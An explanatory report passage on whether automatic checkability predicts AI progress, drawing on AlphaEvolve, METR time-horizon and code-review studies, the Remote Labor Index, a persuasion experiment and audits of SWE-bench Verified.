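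Stroebl and colleagues found a similar limit in programming. They accepted programs that passed a benchmark's original tests, then ran them against a more thorough set. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the researchers penalized false passes, since a hidden bug can do damage, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems that take many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

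The same tests can become less reliable as models improve. Iyengar found that only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs. GPT-4o's accepted programs were still right more often, because it wrote far fewer wrong ones. But its mistakes were harder to catch, so a developer who tested a verifier on an older model should probably test it again on a newer one.

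If the verifier gives each attempt a graded score, picking the highest-scoring attempt instead of a random accepted one can sometimes raise the ceiling on accuracy. In Iyengar's data, picking by a score that combined many automated judges was right 86–93% of the time on one mathematics benchmark, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that language models had accepted. On a set of hard science questions, however, it did slightly worse than a single judgment by a language model. Whether graded scores help depends on how accurate the verifier is among the attempts it scores highest.

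### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, the Google system that improved on earlier hexagon packings, shows how far search can go with a good verifier. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the original announcement, describes it as a combination of language models and automated evaluators. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidate solutions. The system then repeats a loop, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to natural selection:

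1. A language model reads some of the better programs found so far and writes altered versions of them.
2. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
3. The system keeps the best ones as material for the next round.

The system also keeps some variety among the programs so that it doesn't search only variations of one idea (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

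GRPO needs answer keys only for its training problems, and the goal is to do well on new problems that have no key. *Rethinking verifiability* points out that AlphaEvolve needs a verifier for the problem it is trying to solve. However, it doesn't need to do well on any other problem. Wei notes that fitting one problem too closely is normally a fault in machine learning, but it does no harm when that problem is unsolved and valuable.

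The early results included a rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the system also made an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review published a year after the launch, lists many more uses:

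| Use | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Planning flows in power grids | A model found workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
| Running calculations on a quantum processor | Circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones |
| Storing data in Google's Spanner database | 20% less surplus writing to storage |
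| Planning routes for the company FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient routes |

A program can compute each of these results. But the figures are the company's own, and the review doesn't report how many problems AlphaEvolve failed to find better solutions for. The results therefore show what the method can do, but not how often it works.

AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are easier for outsiders to check. Znews' *Google gây sốc*, a Vietnamese news report, describes five improved bounds on Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number R(3,13) is the smallest number of party guests that guarantees either three people who all know each other or thirteen who are all strangers. AlphaEvolve raised the known lower bound from 60 to 61 by finding an arrangement of 60 guests with neither kind of group. Such an arrangement is very hard to find, but a program can check it by searching for those groups. Each of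 the five bounds rose by only one, but the old records had stood for 6 to 20 years.

Other groups have reproduced much of this. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system built on the same idea, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Google has also extended the approach to formal proof. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) combines teams of AI agents with formal checking to improve quantum algorithms for chemistry and fusion research.

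People still have to write the evaluator, which can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions. They often noticed a missing condition only after seeing early results. For example, a delivery company might ask for the shortest routes and realize only after seeing them that drivers need lunch breaks.

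### Training without an automatic check

When no automatic check exists, developers can train a model to imitate human work, for example by having it read many legal briefs and learn to predict what the lawyers wrote. Guo and colleagues argue that this is weaker than practice with an automatic check because people have to produce the examples, which is slow, and a model that copies them can't discover better methods than the ones those people used. Imitation also reproduces mistakes, since the briefs aren't labeled to show which arguments helped the client.

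How much a model can gain by imitation depends on whose work it copies. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a small model that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The small model solved clearly more problems than it had before this training, whether it was given one attempt or many. Imitation can therefore add a lot of ability where a better performer already exists. It is a less promising way to surpass the best human lawyers, because there is no better lawyer to copy.

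The other fallback is to train on tasks that can be checked automatically and hope that the skills carry over to tasks that can't. Karpathy says that this requires keeping one's "fingers crossed", and DeepSeek-R1's development partly supports his caution. A training stage focused on reasoning raised the model's AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. On two benchmarks that use a language model to judge answers to open-ended requests, one score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Those two scores rose much more, to 87.6 and 92.3, in the last stage, when training also covered general requests and a separate model scored the answers.

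*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) tested transfer between much more similar tasks. Practicing basic skills for organizing numbers along a line did little to help models organize points in two dimensions, which required one new operation. Practice on formally stated problems also brought only modest gains on the same kind of problem in ordinary language. These results are discouraging for tasks like psychotherapy, which differ from mathematics much more than the tasks in the paper differ from each other. To avoid relying on transfer alone, developers can replace the missing check with a judged score, such as one based on a rubric.

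### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether training with verifiable rewards gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. The usual test is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If training adds new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model can't solve even with many attempts.

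Yue and colleagues found the opposite. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 128 attempts solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. In one training run, the success rate of single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues infer that training makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but that it loses some of the rarer ones.

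*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@*k* gives credit for lucky guesses. On a measure that requires correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, the trained models outperformed the base models at every number of attempts. But lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole effect. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems that the models had solved, and for 24 of 25 problems on one benchmark, the base model had produced at least one sound solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is very hard. However, they tested models of at most 32 billion parameters and left open whether much more training would change the result.

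Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the gain in reliability can be very useful. A high pass@*k* score helps in practice only if someone can pick out the right answer among the *k* attempts, which takes a near-perfect verifier at the time of use. A student who asks for help with a mathematics problem has no answer key, so a model that is usually right the first time helps her much more than one that produces a right answer somewhere among 128 attempts.

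Other experiments suggest that training can add abilities under the right conditions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice on solvable parts of a task can produce solutions that the base model lacked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to groups of attempts that all fail, which give the model no reward to learn from on problems just beyond its ability. It proposes a curriculum to get around this.

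Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these findings by asking whether the base model ever produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step separately. If it can do both, training mostly makes it more reliable, as Yue and colleagues found. If it can carry out the steps but rarely combines them, training may teach it a new combination, provided it sometimes succeeds by chance. If it lacks some of the steps, rewards alone are unlikely to help.

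The GRPO example shows why occasional success matters. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in five, about 83% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one success. If it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, only about one group in 12,500 will, and the model learns nothing from the others. Qu saw this effect in experiments with three small models on artificial tasks. Some models could carry out every step reliably but didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After they had seen a modest number of worked examples of the full task, the same kind of training produced large gains. The tasks were much simpler than real work, but the results suggest that a developer whose model always fails should collect some good examples for it to imitate before spending more on the verifier.

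## Does measurability predict what AI systems can do?

If automatic checks make tasks easier to train for, AI systems should have improved fastest on tasks that have them. Benchmark scores broadly fit this prediction. But tasks with automatic checks differ from the rest in many other ways, and some evidence contradicts the prediction.

### Benchmarks scored by programs and by people

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress. Every problem has a definite answer, so a program can score it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of the problems when Epoch launched the set in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that between those dates Epoch corrected errors in 42% of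 all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Better answer keys therefore explain part of the rise, but they would explain less than half of it if Tier 4 had a similar share of errors.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a program also scores, rose even faster. The best model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement for its Astra model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that this score depends on memory-management features that OpenAI designed, and that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup.

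Scores have risen more slowly where people judge the work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each project has a brief, the client's files and the finished work of a professional, who typically took 11.5 hours (the median) and charged $200. One client wants a 3D model of her engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one, plus realistic images of it in two colors of gold.

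An AI agent receives the brief and files and submits its own version. Three evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent in the original study, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5% and would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 that the professionals charged. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5, the highest so far. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1% for Fable 5, about eight months after the first results.

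| Benchmark | Who or what checks the work | Best score at launch | Best later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | A program | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | A program | About 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Three people | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (about eight months later) |

Percentages can exaggerate the contrast, because going from 2% to 4% can take as much improvement as going from 50% to 67%. Both changes double the odds of success (successes divided by failures). On FrontierMath Tier 4, the odds rose from about 1:19 to about 41:1 in 14 months, an average increase of roughly 60% a month. On the Remote Labor Index, they rose by roughly 28% a month, so by this measure progress on freelance work was slower but still fast.

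The comparison is rough because each rate is calculated from only two scores, and the FrontierMath series ends with a newer model than the freelance series. Part of the rise on the Remote Labor Index also comes from more generous test conditions. The later agents had up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. They also had a second agent that critiqued their work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out.

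### How reliable are the evaluators?

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time about whether a project passed. However, nearly all the projects failed. Two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time, almost always because both rejected the project. The 94.4% figure is therefore weak evidence that the evaluators would agree on which projects deserve to pass.

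Better evidence comes from a second exercise, in which evaluators compared the work of two AI agents and either chose the better one or called them equal. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. People can apparently judge this kind of work with some consistency. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less often on whether work passes as AI work becomes more complex, though more experienced evaluators or more time might offset this.

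Checking the projects is also fairly quick. The average pass-or-fail evaluation took 11.4 minutes, while the professionals needed an average of 28.9 hours to do the work. But the evaluators had a large advantage over a client who commissions a new ring design, because they could compare the AI's version with a finished professional one.

Mazeika and colleagues also chose the projects partly because they were easy to evaluate. They left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that involves dealing with clients or a team, such as tutoring or project management. The Remote Labor Index therefore covers tasks of intermediate measurability and provides little evidence about the tasks that are hardest to measure. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score on this index, or on the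 similar benchmarks GDPval and APEX-Agents, wouldn't imply that AI could take over a whole digital profession, because the tasks are well defined and self-contained.

### Why the freelance projects failed

Many of AI's failures on freelance work weren't matters of taste, so the lack of an automatic way to score taste probably doesn't fully explain them. In the original study, 17.6% of the AI deliverables had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete. For example, some agents handed in an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. A simple program could catch both faults. Poor quality, which is harder to define, affected 45.6% of deliverables. Some deliverables had several faults.

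The successes don't fit the prediction well either. The few AI deliverables that matched or beat the professional's were mostly creative, such as sound effects for a retro video game, a voice-over mixed with music, and logos. People are much more likely to disagree about whether a logo is good than about whether a floor plan matches the client's sketch, yet agents did better on logos. With so few successes, the pattern may not hold for later models.

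Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents being unable to inspect their own work, especially in architecture and game development, where checking the work means viewing a 3D model from several sides or playing the game. This suggests that a check helps only if the agent can perform it. A client can see at once that a house changes shape between two images, but an agent that can't use the 3D software reliably may miss it. Adding the critic agent, which opened files and compared them with the brief, improved results in the later tests.

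Benchmark results also differ partly because the checks differ. According to the Center for AI Safety, human evaluators passed 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects, while an automated judge passed 17.9% of the same projects. Similarly, in METR's *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the human developers' tests on 38% of tasks, but none of the code that reviewers examined was ready to use. A model can therefore look better at checkable tasks partly because the check doesn't measure everything people want.

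### Time horizons and messy tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve that relates each model's success to the time people needed:

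P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person takes to do the task, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which its chance of success is one half. The horizon is measured in the person's time, not the model's. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes and on 20% of tasks that take a person four hours.

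Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Measurements beyond 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Nearly all of these tasks are scored automatically, so the steep rise is mostly evidence about checkable work.

The same kind of curve doesn't fit the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety found that success there didn't fall as tasks took professionals longer. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which can be quick for a skilled musician. Transcription is also fairly easy to check, since someone can play the notes back and compare them with the recording.

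Kwa and colleagues also asked whether models do worse on tasks that resemble the disorder of real work. They listed 16 features of "messiness", marked each as present or absent in a task, and added them up. Several concern measurability, including whether:

- scoring requires more than an automatic program;
- the task description leaves out how the work will be scored;
- the model has no way to verify its own work;
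- it is hard to tell what difference an action made;
- the task is hard to reset.

Others, such as a limited resource, a changing environment or the need to coordinate in real time, have little to do with checking.

Models did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. Among tasks that take a person equally long, each additional messiness feature lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. The messiness score combines features related to checking results with many others, so this drop can't be attributed to measurability alone.

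Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a less messy group and found no sign that models' progress on the messier tasks was much slower or had stopped. METR observed something similar about code when it later compared tests with human review. The agents were partway to meeting goals such as good documentation, and their progress on these goals might be about as fast as on the parts that tests cover, but from a lower level.

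Forecasts depend heavily on whether AI performance on messy tasks is only lower or also improving more slowly. Suppose a model's horizon on messy tasks is an eighth of its horizon on clean ones, and both double every four months. The messy horizon would reach today's clean horizon after three doublings, or one year. If the messy horizon doubled only once a year, the same step would take three years and the gap would keep widening. The data from Kwa and colleagues fit a similar rate of improvement on both kinds of task better than a slower rate on messy ones.

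This evidence covers only moderately messy tasks. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 messiness features and none had more than eight, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. The evidence therefore can't rule out that progress continues at the same rate up to some level of messiness and slows sharply beyond it.

### Comparing horizons across domains

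METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other benchmarks. For the best models of mid-2025, horizons in software, competition mathematics and science questions ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for tasks done through a computer's screen, such as changing a setting in a program, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

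Measurability doesn't easily explain these differences. A script can confirm that an agent changed the right setting just as easily as it can confirm a numerical answer. Driving also has a fairly clear measure, the distance a car covers before a person has to take over. The weak results in computer use more likely came from models' difficulty with reading screens and a shortage of suitable training data. That gap may also have narrowed since, as OpenAI says that Astra sets a new standard in computer use. An automatic check doesn't guarantee that models are good at a task at a given time, though it may help developers improve them once they work on it seriously.

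METR's estimates outside software are less precise than those in the original study, because many benchmarks have no record of how long people took on each task. Nearly all of the benchmarks also have objective scores, so the comparison can't show how well AI systems do on tasks without them.

### What people use AI for

If measurability limits what people can safely hand over to AI, usage records should show that they use it more for tasks whose results they can check. The RL Feasibility Index makes predictions of this kind, but Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet compared them with actual automation.

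Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) provide a partial comparison in *Who Delegates to AI?*, a study of "skill files", which are written instructions for how an AI agent should do a particular kind of work, such as preparing a weekly sales report. Writing one takes more commitment than asking a chatbot a question, so Lee and colleagues treat it as evidence that someone has delegated the task. They collected about 888,000 work-related files from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A language model converted each file's description and each O\*NET task into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An occupation's adoption score is the average similarity between its tasks and all the descriptions.

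They then compared the ranking of occupations with three others. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Measure of occupations | What it estimates | Rank correlation with skill files |
|---|---|---|
| RL Feasibility Index | Where AI could learn by reinforcement learning | 0.56 |
| Eloundou and colleagues' broadest measure | Where AI and added software could save time | 0.47 |
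| Observed use of Claude | Where people use an AI chatbot | 0.26 |

This order is what we would expect if delegation depended more than casual use on tasks being trainable and checkable. But checkability may explain only a small part of it. As with the older exposure measures, much of the agreement may come from the divide between physical and office work. Lee and colleagues don't report the correlation for digital tasks alone, which would be much more informative.

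The occupations with the highest adoption scores also raise doubts. Computer programmers come first, which fits the prediction, but they also write most of what appears on GitHub. Management analysts come third, although it can take years to learn whether their advice helped a company. Payroll clerks, whose work is much easier to check, don't appear in the top 20. Because many skill files use the vocabulary of planning and analysis, an average similarity of wording may also reflect how a task is worded more than whether anyone has delegated it.

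Another of their findings fits the prediction better. Adoption scores were lower for occupations that usually require a master's degree or more, even when current AI tools could help equally with the work. Within this group, better-paid occupations had lower scores, while in the other groups they had higher ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that this work may be harder to specify in advance, which would also make it harder to check. But they note that highly educated professionals may have more freedom to decide how fast to turn their work into written routines, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

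Conversations with chatbots show a different pattern. In *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025) used a dataset from Anthropic that matches four million conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. They had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate each task from 1 to 10 on 35 traits, and compared the ratings with each task's share of conversations.

People used Claude slightly more for tasks that require generating ideas (a rank correlation of 0.17) or original output (0.15), and slightly less for repetitive tasks (−0.13) and tasks with predictable outcomes (−0.14). The last correlation doesn't necessarily count against the prediction, because an outcome can be measurable without being predictable. For example, the result of debugging a program is unpredictable but easy to check. A routine wellness talk at an office, on the other hand, may go as planned without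 anyone knowing whether it did any good.

All of these correlations are weak. Even the one for idea generation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in how tasks rank by use. In addition, 5% of the tasks account for 59% of the conversations, so a few popular tasks such as programming may matter more than any general trait. A task's share of conversations also depends on how many people do it.

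Still, the popularity of idea generation makes sense if people use AI differently when they stay involved. Someone who asks for 20 names for a bakery doesn't need an objective check, because she can read the list in a minute and pick one she likes, even if the other 19 are bad. If an agent chose the name, registered it and ordered the sign, she would need much more confidence in its judgment. Measurability is therefore probably a better guide to where people will let AI work alone than to where they will find it useful.

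### Is persuasion a measurable task?

Persuasion is perhaps the best counterexample to the idea that AI excels only where results are easy to check, since few people would have grouped it with checkable tasks like mathematics and programming. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

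Persuasion is much easier to check when it is measured by donations. The amount given is a matter of fact, is known as soon as the conversation ends, and allows comparisons by degree. It is a noisy measure because some people would have given anyway, but random assignment can deal with this, as in the job center example. This narrow version of persuasion scores reasonably well on most of Wei's five properties.

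It does much worse on Karpathy's conditions for practice. A person who has heard an appeal can't return to the state she was in before it, so a thousand fundraising attempts require a thousand people, whereas a program can score a thousand answers to a mathematics problem in seconds. Developers could use simulated listeners instead, but these would have the same weakness as the simulated students for AI tutors.

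The donation experiment therefore counts against a strong version of verifier's law, in which AI surpasses experts only on tasks it can easily practice with automatic checks. A model might have learned to persuade in other ways, for example from the speeches, advertisements and arguments in its training text. The experiment fits a weaker version, in which automatic checks are one of several things that make a task easier to learn.

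Donations are also only a proxy for what a charity wants. It would like donors to give again next year and not to feel pressured or misled. If a conversation is meant to help people reach better-founded opinions, a change of mind doesn't show success, since a skilled speaker can also persuade people of something false. AI may thus be very good at the measurable part of persuasion, but it is unclear how good it is at the rest.

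Almost any task has some feature that someone can count, so a defender of the law could declare persuasion measurable after AI had succeeded at it. To prevent this, researchers need to rate how checkable tasks are before they know how well AI does on them. The RL Feasibility Index does this to some extent. Among digital occupations, it gives relatively low scores to editors, writers and physicists, whose work language models already speed up. Slow progress in these fields over the next few years would be evidence in favor of the index.

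### Data, demand and attention

Even a strong correlation between checkability and progress wouldn't show that one causes the other. Programming has quick tests, but it also has billions of lines of public code for models to learn from and customers who pay well for help. AI researchers also write code themselves, so they notice a model's mistakes and benefit from fixing them. Each of these advantages could have produced rapid progress even without the tests.

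Machine translation became very useful before developers began training language models with verifiable rewards, even though translations are hard to check. This was possible because the systems could imitate the vast number of translations that people had already written. Plentiful data can apparently make up for the lack of an easy check, at least up to the skill level of the people who produced the data.

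Commercial demand has a similar effect. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink point out that building a training environment is a fixed cost, so automation pays only if people perform the task often enough. A company might build one for insurance claims, which clerks process by the million, but not for checking the tuning of church organs, even though a device can measure a pipe's pitch precisely. If AI were better at processing claims than at checking organs, the size of the market could be the reason.

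Less checkable work may soon get data and attention too. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite reports that Meta has begun recording its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train agents, and that startups are building virtual offices where agents can practice. If agents then improve quickly at office tasks with no clear score, data would look more important than checkability. Checkability would look more important if they improve mainly at tasks with clear scores, even though the recordings cover both kinds.

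Experiments on a single model can rule out some of these alternatives. Guo and colleagues rewarded one base model for correct answers, and its AIME score rose by a large margin. Neither market demand nor a different starting model can explain that gain. This result shows that an automatic check helps on a task that has one, but not how far AI will fall short on tasks without one, because developers can use other training methods there.

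### Benchmarks that nobody builds

The evidence also underrepresents tasks that are hard to check, and this gap is difficult to fill. Wei notes in his essay on verifier's law that hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular. Researchers prefer tests they can run quickly on every new model, and companies like to announce scores that are hard to dispute. As a result, most of the famous cases of AI progress come from checkable tasks, whether or not AI is also improving at other tasks.

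Verifier's law is difficult to refute because benchmarks tend to leave out tasks whose outcomes are hard to measure. Suppose AI became excellent at advising couples on whether to divorce. No benchmark would record it, because nobody agrees on what good advice is and the consequences take years to appear, so the law would still seem to hold. Benchmarks would also not record it if AI were terrible at this, so people who rely on them could overestimate what AI can do in general.

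Even the benchmarks that rely on human judgment have this problem to some degree. The Remote Labor Index left out projects whose results come late. METR compared tests with human review only on tasks for which developers had already written good tests, and it notes that these may be more clearly defined than ordinary programming work. Researchers could reduce the problem by sampling tasks from real jobs before deciding how to grade them, and by reporting the share they had to leave out because nobody could judge the result.

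## What does an automatic score miss, and what happens when it becomes the target?

An automatic score covers only what someone managed to write into a program. Software tests, for example, usually don't check whether other developers can read, maintain and build on the code. METR measured what automatic scores miss in two studies by asking people to review code that a program had already scored.

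### The same code under tests and under review

In the first study, mentioned earlier and dated August 2025, code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of tasks, but none of the reviewed code was ready to use. METR chose 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each, averaging 1.3 hours. One task was to write a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting characters such as the family emoji, which a computer stores as several symbols joined together. The developer who originally did this task also wrote 26 tests for it.

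The agent never saw the tests. Because there were so few tasks, its pass rate has a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's researchers read one attempt per task and judged whether the project could merge it into its official code without substantial extra work. They excluded attempts in which the agent had found the original developer's solution online. The table shows what was wrong with the 15 attempts they reviewed.

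| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as fragile or wordy code | 64% | 50% |

One of the four passing attempts didn't do its main job correctly, so it was a false pass even by the tests' own standard. The other problems were about as common among attempts that passed as among those that failed. In this small sample, passing the tests was a poor indicator of the qualities they didn't cover.

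A count of zero usable attempts makes the agent look worse than it was. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring an attempt up to standard, and 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. That is about a third of the time the original developers took to do the tasks from scratch. The estimates are very rough, and the people who made them weren't the projects' own developers. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, whereas someone who writes a short program for her own use may not care about documentation.

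### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

The second study, from March 2026, was larger and used the projects' own reviewers. METR took its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that users had reported in 12 open-source projects. An AI system's code passes if it satisfies the tests that came with the human developer's fix. METR recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to merge, from three of these projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They were not told who or what had written each change.

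The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They judged the average human change to be 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections probably came from differences of opinion about the final details.

A model shouldn't lose points for a level of disagreement that human developers also face, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

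Adjusted rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%, which means they accept its changes half as often as the human-written changes that the projects had merged.

On average, the share of the models' changes that maintainers accepted was 34.9 points below the share that passed the tests, or 24.2 points below after the adjustment. These figures imply that about 58% of the changes passed and that maintainers accepted about 23%. The adjustment divides 23% by 0.68, which gives 34%, or 24 points below 58%.

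The adjustment is reasonable but imprecise. With only 47 human changes, the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. A raw rate of 34% could therefore mean an adjusted rate anywhere from 42% to 62%, though the average gap would still be at least 16 points. The division also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change by mistake. If they accepted one bad change in ten, a raw rate of 34% would mean that only about 41% of the model's changes were as good as the human ones. The adjustment may therefore overstate the models' performance.

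Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the reported problem or broke another part of the project. Others worked but were badly written. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the benchmark's tests don't score. Models can therefore improve in ways that an automatic score misses.

The choice of verifier also greatly affects a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on these problems at about 50 minutes based on the tests and about eight minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both estimates are uncertain because most of the problems are similar in length.

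METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises the work after a reviewer comments on it. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The review also differed from normal practice because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks and METR told them to ignore missing tests.

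METR's study shows a clear gap between tests and review, but can't establish whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

A maintainer's approval is itself only a proxy for what users want. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by coding agents that were meant to make software run faster. Of 30 merged changes whose effect the researchers measured, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made things slower. Most of the tests that came with the changes also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown that anything had improved. In this case, timing the program would have revealed that some of the changes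 reviewers approved didn't make it faster.

### Tests that reject good work

Automatic scores can also be too low. When OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, software engineers screened 1,699 problems for unfair tests and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of those 500, which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

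The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One problem was to make a diagram tool show extra information about a program's data. Its tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a programmer who solved the problem with a function of any other name would fail.

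In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the problem description didn't include. In one case, a developer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The benchmark's description mentions only one, but the tests cover all three.

The 82 faulty problems make up 59.4% of those audited and about 16% of the whole benchmark. The Decoder incorrectly reported that at least 59.4% of the whole benchmark was flawed. The unaudited problems may also contain faults, but o3 solved most of them consistently, so the tests for those problems can't be rejecting every good solution.

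METR found far fewer wrongly rejected solutions. Its maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found an acceptable change for only one of them. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, while METR's sample was small and not random. A faulty test also does no harm when the solution it rejects is wrong anyway.

OpenAI also found that models' training data had included some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce the original fixes or exact details of certain problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that the setting came from the software's release notes, which were in its training data. A skilled programmer without that knowledge would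 probably have failed, so passing this test suggested that the answer had leaked.

These faults matter most near the top of the scale. If the 82 faulty problems were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so much of any further rise could have come from memorization.
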